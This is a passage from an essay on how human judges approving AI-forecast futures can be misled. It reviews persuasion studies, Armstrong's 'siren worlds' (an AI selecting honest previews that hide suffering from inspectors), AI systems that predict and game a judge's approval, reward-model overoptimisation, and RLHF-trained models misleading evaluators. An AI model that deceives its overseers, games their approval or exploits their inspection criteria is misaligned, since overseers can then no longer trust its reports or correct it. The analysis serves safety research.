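| Chose limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Chose life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Average score on five questions about the disease | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed their choice within six weeks (of those reached) | 29% | 6% |

The video repeated the narration that everyone had already heard, so it added pictures but no new verbal information. The video group therefore heard the description twice, which may account for some of its better score.

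Some later trials found larger effects. *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 50 patients in which 91% of those who saw a video chose comfort care, compared with 22% of those who only heard a description. The review notes that the trial was small and that the assessors knew who had seen the video. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* summarizes a trial with 246 heart-failure patients, in which 68% of those who received a video and a checklist preferred to forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of the others. But *Death in the Digital Age* reports that in a trial with 76 people at a rural clinic, a dementia video made comfort care only slightly more popular. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reports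 that video is the most common technology in digital aids for such decisions.

Written stories can also change choices. Researchers asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia to choose between two treatments for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The jurors read that angioplasty helps 50% of patients and bypass surgery helps 75%. With only these statistics, 58% chose surgery. Another group also read, for each treatment, about two patients it had helped and two it had not, and only 34% of them chose surgery. A third group read about three surgical successes and one failure, which matched the 75% rate, but still only 37% chose surgery.

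So four stories in the right proportion had nearly the same effect as four in the wrong proportion. The proportion did matter in a version with only two stories about angioplasty, where 44% chose surgery after reading about three successes and one failure, and 30% after reading about one of each. It's hard to say which group chose best, because bypass surgery is a major operation and a person could reasonably prefer angioplasty even though it helps fewer patients.

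### Does the video inform or distort?

On one reading, the dementia video distorts the choice by making one woman stand for everyone with the disease. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that people can manipulate videos to favour a point of view, and that they did not test videos of patients of another race or sex. A film of a patient smiling at music on a good afternoon could have been just as true. Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021) show in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, a review of 170 articles, that even a single written story can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, people who read about a woman's severe allergic reaction to an over-the-counter medicine used less of it over the next two weeks.

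The video may instead convey something that words and numbers can't. People who hear that a patient "cannot communicate" may imagine someone who struggles to find words, but the video shows a woman who doesn't respond to her visitors at all. Shaffer and colleagues also cite evidence that stories can help people predict their own feelings more accurately. In the dementia trial, a good medical vocabulary was associated with choosing comfort care about as strongly as watching the video was. The video may therefore have had the same effect as understanding the description better. But people with a good medical vocabulary also tended to be healthier and better educated, which could explain their choices.

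The answers six weeks later slightly favour the second reading. If the video had merely upset people for an afternoon, many should have changed their minds, but few did. When 86% of a group give the same answer, many will repeat it by chance. A measure called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.79 for the video group and 0.35 for the others.

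However, a vivid memory of an unrepresentative patient could produce equally stable choices. The results may also be biased, because the researcher who filmed and edited the video made all the follow-up calls and knew who had watched it.

A better test would show different groups films of different patients with the same disease. If people's choices depended mainly on which patient they saw, the films would be distorting those choices. If the choices were similar across groups, the films would probably be conveying something the patients had in common. Researchers could also compare the choices with those of people who have cared for a relative with dementia for years, through good days and bad. If the video brings viewers' choices closer to the caregivers', it is probably informing the viewers.

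The most direct test would be to ask people afterwards whether they had chosen well. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers could answer as soon as they learned whether the product suited them. People with advanced dementia can no longer answer, and the medical panel would have to wait ten years to do so.

In the dementia trials, people were asked what they would want if they had the disease, so their answers didn't depend on how likely they were to get it. The medical panel, however, has to weigh a 5% chance of closures. The trials therefore support using film to show what closures would be like, but they don't show that people who have watched such a film still weigh a 5% chance correctly.

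### When an AI tells the story

A human storyteller can sway a panel, and an AI may be much better at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and an AI by about 21p.

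The AI does not seem to have won by telling moving stories. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

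Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the number of facts in an AI's messages mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored the messages to the reader. But studies of tailoring have had conflicting results, and one found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. A Last Judge would be especially vulnerable to tailoring because the AI would need to study only one person.

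Taking the farmer out of the preview would therefore not make it neutral. A dry report listing forty true advantages of the candidate values and five drawbacks could be as persuasive as a film. False claims might also persuade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader was lying.

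The researchers told these AI systems to persuade people. Nobody should give a forecaster that instruction, but a forecaster rewarded in training whenever a panel said yes might learn the same methods. A panel with a week to deliberate and experts to consult would probably be harder to persuade than survey participants in a 14-minute chat.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the panel votes on the day of the preview, it decides on the candidate values while the persuasion is strongest. Voting some months later would avoid much of that effect, but panel members would also forget some of what they learned and would need the forecast in front of them.

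### Balanced pairs of stories

The ministry could match every favourable story with an unfavourable one. There is some evidence that this reduces slant. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which one-sided social media comments about home births changed readers' attitudes, but comments from several points of view did not.

A balanced pair can still mislead the panel about probability, because closures have a 5% chance but take up half of what it sees. To match the original forecast, the ministry would need twenty stories: fourteen from futures that go well, five from futures where little changes and one from a future with closures. The jurors' choices suggest that even these twenty stories might not have the same effect as the bare statistics.

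Pairs are more useful for comparing people within the same future. The ministry could show the farmer together with a city patient whose treatment the closures paid for. The panel would then see who gains and who loses if hospitals close, and could read the probability from the table.

Shaffer and colleagues distinguish between stories about what an illness or treatment is like, how somebody made a decision, and how things turned out. The ministry could use only the first kind, since stories can convey experience well, and use statistics to show how things usually turn out. It could also do without stories, since Shaffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify making them a required part of decision aids.

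### Stories with numbers attached

The way a number is presented affects how well people use it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question, although the second percentage can't be higher than the first. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. The figure fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

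The ministry could introduce the farmer's story in the same way. Rural hospitals close in 5 of every 100 futures. Suppose that in those futures 20 of every 1,000 rural emergency patients die because of the longer journey. A rural emergency patient would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying the way the farmer does (5/100 × 20/1,000). Before the film starts, panel members should see the figures for the larger group and could write down their own estimates.

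Showing the statistics as a picture can help as well. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, gave people a similar choice of angina treatments, together with patients' stories. 40% of people chose bypass surgery when they saw a picture of the statistics, compared with 27% when they didn't. A quiz about the treatments' advantages and disadvantages made no difference, so being made to think about the choice was apparently not enough.

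Even 40% is well below the 58% of jurors who chose surgery without reading any stories, although the two experiments had different participants. Pictures also seem to do little against wishful thinking. In more recent research, diagrams showing how many people in a group would have each outcome did not reduce optimism bias. A panel that badly wants shorter waiting lists might see five dark figures among a hundred and still feel sure that its country will be among the other ninety-five.

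### Several narrators

A second narrator can make the problem worse if both tell the same story. In a survey of 1,616 middle-aged and older Americans, two consistent patient testimonials strongly affected which treatment people recommended, while a single testimonial had no significant effect. Two narrators working from the same forecast would seem to confirm each other without adding any evidence. Telling the panel which narrator is more reliable may not help much. In research cited by Shaffer and colleagues, people gave stories from an anti-vaccination website as much weight as stories from a neutral news site.

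A better design would have one narrator argue for approval and another for refusal. Both would need access to the full forecast, so that each could expose false claims the panel would miss. They would also need the same word limit, or the one that produced more claims would have an advantage. The drawback of a limit is that the panel may feel it learns less, as participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did when the AI had to be brief.

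The ministry could also measure how much presentation affects approval by showing trial panels the same future in different ways. Suppose 70% of 200 people approve the candidate values after reading the table, but only 50% of another 200 approve after also seeing the film. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. If the people who saw the film put the chance of closures at 20%, although the table gave 5%, the film has misled them. If both groups put it at 5%, they disagree about how bad closures would be, and the second group may have learned something from the film.

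The same trial would be harder to run for a Last Judge. One person can't be split into two groups. Testing the preview on other people would reveal the predicted outcome to hundreds of them, and part of the reason for having a single judge was to keep that outcome secret.

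## Choosing among futures by how good they look

Even if a preview is accurate, fairly sampled and plainly told, the judge may approve a terrible future if it was selected because the judge would like it. Armstrong (2014) makes this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, using a thought experiment in which every forecast is honest.

### An evil AI that has to tell the truth

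Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is evil but safely confined. People ask it to design future worlds, each with a plan for creating it, and then inspect the designs. If they approve one, the plan will work exactly as described. The AI must do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

The inspectors may look wherever they like. Armstrong's term "inspection criteria" covers everything they use to examine and rate a world, including their values, where they look, how they follow up a first impression, the statistics they rely on, and any schemes for finding out what is really going on. But these criteria are far simpler than a whole future universe, so the AI can design a "siren world" that satisfies them and contains as much suffering as possible in the parts they don't reach.

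Suspicion may not protect the inspector. In Armstrong's story, the world looks complicated and wrong at first, but something about it makes the inspector want to look closer. As she investigates, each doubt leads to an answer that seems to teach her more about her own values. A broad-minded Last Judge, who expects a good future to be shocking, might be especially easy to win over this way.

A siren world for the medical panel could be much duller. Suppose the panel always checks death rates, visits twelve hospitals and talks to nurses. An AI that knows this could offer values that produce low death rates and excellent hospitals but leave psychiatric patients miserable and locked up in institutions that nobody on the panel thinks to visit.

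### Why the search needs no villain

The evil AI is only there to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a program that searches all possible futures for the one people would rate highest may find a siren world even if nobody intends harm.

Armstrong grants that siren worlds may be much rarer than good worlds that look equally attractive, because a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery that hides it. But the search may also find marketing worlds, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world may hide nothing terrible and still be a bad place to live.

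He illustrates this with two superintelligences. One looks after happy, independent people and leaves them alone. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. If an outsider rates both worlds on a scale that the superintelligences know, the puppet world can always score higher, because happy people don't spend their days proving to a possible observer that they are happy.

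Adding more checks changes what the search favours. If a world has to pass a statistical summary, an automated test and a human inspection, the search will select the world that is best at passing all three. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the AI supply its designs in an open format, so that other AIs could check whether the inhabitants were puppets. This might rule out puppets, but the search would still favour any other fault that the checkers missed.

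For the search to end badly, four things have to be true:

1. Some bad futures satisfy the inspection criteria.
2. Some of these score higher than the best of the good futures.
3. The search is wide enough to reach one of them.
4. The future with the highest score takes effect.

A reader disputed the second premise, arguing that the things people value tend to occur together. A country with little poverty usually also has less crime and fewer unwanted pregnancies, and engineers who design a car for speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic even if nobody asks them to. Armstrong answered that two good things may both be plentiful in many worlds, but the world with the most of one may have none of the other. The world with the fewest abortions might be one where nobody conceives or no people exist. The reader replied that a future society has to be built by and with human beings, which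 limits how far anyone could push one quality at the expense of the rest.

This reply is persuasive for an AI with modest powers. A health service that pleases its patients is probably treating most of them well, because that is the easiest way to please them. But the more control an AI has over what people do and say, the more easily it can make a bad outcome look good.

Another reader asked how anyone could search through possible universes at all. Armstrong had been thinking of a proposal by Paul Christiano, who pointed out that it used exhaustive search only to find mathematical descriptions of physics and human brains, not good worlds. But Armstrong also had in mind a simpler case, ratification, in which people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it.

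### Does a narrower search help?

Armstrong recommends searching fewer worlds. A reader objected that a small random sample should contain, on average, the same share of bad worlds as a large one. Armstrong replied that if the top-ranked world is always chosen, the result depends on whether the sample contains even one siren world, not on the share of bad ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one world in a million is a siren that outscores all others, and one in a thousand is worth having. The program draws worlds at random and picks the one with the highest score.

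| Worlds searched | Chance that a siren wins | Chance that a good world wins | Chance of finding neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 99.0% | almost none |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% | almost none |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | almost none |

The chance that N worlds include a siren is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N. The reader was right that the expected share of sirens is one in a million in every row, but picking the highest-scoring world turns that tiny share into a large chance of disaster when N is large. Another reader compared each new draw to pressing a button that pays money but has a small chance of killing you. It makes sense to press it a few times if the reward is large enough, but not forever.

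Searching less has a limit too. There are a thousand good worlds for every siren world, and no random search of this kind can give better odds than that. With one draw, a good world is a thousand times as likely as a siren, but there is a 99.9% chance of getting neither. If a siren world would be more than a thousand times as bad as a good world is good, even a single draw does more harm than good on average.

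The reader also objected that even if the score is useless for comparing acceptable worlds, the world with the highest score should be no worse on average than an acceptable world picked at random. It would be worse only if the highest-scoring worlds were disproportionately bad. The objection is correct. In the table, that condition is simply an assumption, made by giving the siren the highest score. The argument for a narrow search therefore depends on the second premise, that the best-looking futures include bad ones.

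### When the AI can predict the verdict

In the earlier calculation, a judge's approval of truthful previews raised the chance that the values were good from 70% to 97.8%. This assumes that nobody picked the candidates because they would pass.

Suppose instead that the candidates come from an AI that has a 70% chance of meaning well. It offers good values if it means well and bad values if it doesn't. In either case, it can predict the judge's verdict on any candidate, and it offers only one that will pass. Since the judge says yes either way, the approval carries no information, and the chance that the AI means well stays at 70%, even though every statement in the preview is true.

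A more careful judge only makes the AI search for longer. If 5% of bad candidates would pass, a bad AI has to consider about 20 before it finds one that passes. If only one in 10,000 would pass, it has to consider about 10,000, which may take a fast computer very little time. Safety would require a judge who rejects every bad candidate the AI could come up with. A judge whose mistakes were random would be harder to exploit, because the AI couldn't tell in advance which bad candidate would pass.

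An AI could do this without malice, simply by treating approval as an obstacle to its goal. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader proposed asking a simulated human brain whether the AI's plans violated liberty. Armstrong replied that an AI maximising something, subject to the brain's approval, would word the question to get the answer it preferred.

### What a high score is worth

Siren worlds are an extreme case of a general problem with choosing by an imperfect score. Each future's score is its true value plus an error. A future with a very high score may be very good, or the judge may have overrated it.

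*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors are heavy-tailed if larger ones become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is often heavy-tailed, because a few people are thousands of times richer than average. Height is light-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as average.

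Kwa and colleagues consider what happens to the true value of accepted options as the score required for acceptance rises. Suppose the error in the score is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is light enough, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter tail, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random, because options then pass mainly on the size of their errors.

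In the following example, true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed errors follow the same curve. The heavy-tailed errors are always at least 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³.

| Score required | Average true value with light-tailed errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
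| Above 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With light-tailed errors, a program would have to search more than a trillion futures to find one that scores above 10, but that future would actually be excellent. With heavy-tailed errors, it would have to search only about a thousand, and the one it found would be hardly better than average.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection finds better options if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exactly right for very good and very bad options but erratic for middling ones, with errors that average to zero. As the required score rises, nearly every option that meets it is a middling one with a large error, so the average true value stays within the middling range however high the required score is. Siren worlds are a worse case, because the judge makes its largest errors about the worst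 futures.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two of the reward models that stand in for human raters in chatbot training. They scored tens of thousands of pieces of text and searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that optimising a language model too strongly for a reward model's score worsens its real performance, an effect called overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because reward models' errors depend on true quality. If so, the reassuring half of their theorem does not apply to today's systems, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to a judge looking at whole futures.

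### Training an AI on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human judges. They trained small, long-outdated language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and was scored by a reward model that imitated people's judgements. In the programming task, it earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests.

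The researchers then asked people to judge the models' work before and after this training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task | Increase in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | Wrong answers that people accepted after training |
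|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. The trained models were better at inventing or picking out evidence for wrong answers, and at keeping their arguments consistent. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the students tended to write. Lack of effort does not explain the students' additional mistakes, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

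Later work has considerably weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may account for much of the result. The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models never received the passages. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and was not rewarded for doing so, so it could increase its reward only by sounding convincing.

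Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again, the newer language model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the results, so they have not shown that the findings about human judges were wrong.

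Wen and colleagues defended their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said they withheld the passages from the reward model because real people with little time can't check every answer against a long document, and that many developers still cut texts short.

The original study is now weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues also found that customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell. The raters in those experiments, as in Wen's flawed one, could not yet check whether the answer was right, and neither can a panel judging a ten-year forecast.

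### Taking the first acceptable future

One of Armstrong's readers suggested drawing worlds at random and taking the first acceptable one. Armstrong agreed that this was better than picking the best of a fixed number of worlds.

If one world in a million is a siren and one in a thousand is good, the chance that the first acceptable world is a siren is about 0.1%. The search takes about a thousand draws on average and always ends with a world that passes. Picking the best of 10,000 worlds makes a siren ten times as likely. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries also keeps the search short, though he proposed it to stop programmers from choosing the outcome that suited them.

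A panel that takes the first acceptable health service may get a merely decent one when a few more draws would have produced a much better one. If the panel raises its standards in response, it loses some of its protection against selecting for errors. Kwa and colleagues' result about raising the bar applies to anyone who picks at random among options that score above it, so a judge who accepts only the futures that look best is again selecting for errors.

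The method also assumes that bad worlds are rare among those that pass. A reader pointed out that an AI with slightly wrong values might produce a world that looks much like a good one, and that people are more likely to build such an AI than a perfect one. Armstrong called this an interesting thought. If three flawed worlds pass for every good one, the first one to pass has a 75% chance of being flawed.

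The draws also have to be random. If the AI chooses the order, it can put the world it prefers first, so accepting the first world that passes lets the AI decide.

### Limiting the choice to 25 decisions

Armstrong also suggested searching only the futures that would follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as which stocks to buy or which of 25 very different AIs to switch on. These decisions have 2^25 (33,554,432) possible combinations. He expected acceptable worlds to be far more common among these futures than among random worlds, because people would have picked the decisions for their importance. He also thought so few worlds were unlikely to include a marketing world.

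This depends on marketing and siren worlds being extremely rare. At the earlier rate of one in a million, 33 million worlds would contain about 33 sirens. At one in 10^120, a rate Armstrong used as an example in the comments, they would almost certainly contain none. Nobody knows the real rate.

Armstrong added a condition he called absolutely crucial, that none of the AIs involved may be trying to do well on the inspection criteria. A reader showed how easily a search could break this condition. Suppose one decision is whether to buy shares in a small company, and the money allows that company to build an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. That AI will exist only if people choose this future, so it has a reason to make the future look good. It might cover the earth with billboards that explain persuasively how to build it. An inspector who looked at a random street in that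 future would read the instructions and might follow them, whatever she had meant to decide.

The condition is even harder to meet for candidate values. Every option puts an AI in charge, and the judge will see how the world looks under that AI. If the AI cares about having been approved, it has a reason to make the visible parts of the world look good to the judge. The panel also misses any future that the 25 decisions don't allow, so whoever picks the decisions settles much of the result in advance.

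### Choosing at random near the top

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how hard an AI optimises. It starts with a base distribution, a source of options that people consider reasonably safe, such as the values a ministry's staff might propose. It ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how common it was in the base distribution.

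If an option has probability p in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution. This holds even if the score is completely wrong about which options are harmful. If one option in a million is a siren and q is one in a thousand, the chance of picking a siren is at most 0.1%.

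Picking the best of N random options has the same kind of guarantee, because an option can be chosen only if it is drawn, which has a chance of at most N times p. Armstrong's search through a thousand random worlds is therefore about as safe as a quantilizer that picks at random from the top thousandth. But in the example above, the search finds no acceptable world 37% of the time. The quantilizer would get a good one 99.9% of the time, since the good worlds and the sirens together make up almost exactly the top thousandth.

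A larger q makes the quantilizer safer but less useful. If it picks from the top hundredth, the risk of a siren falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a good world falls to 10%, because most of the options it keeps are mediocre.

Developers of chatbots usually limit optimisation in another way, by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Their usual measure of this change, KL divergence, is an average over everything the model might do. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to its original behaviour by this measure and still get an enormous average reward. It can do this by occasionally producing a vastly overrated answer, and its answers need not be any more useful overall. A quantilizer prevents this by capping how much more likely any option can become.

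The guarantee is only relative to the base distribution, so someone has to find a base distribution that is safe and still contains good options. If one in a hundred of the ministry staff's proposals would be catastrophic, a quantilizer that picks from the top hundredth might pick a catastrophe every time. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. At 0.1% per decision, the chance of at least one siren in a thousand independent decisions is 63%, the same as in the search through a million worlds.
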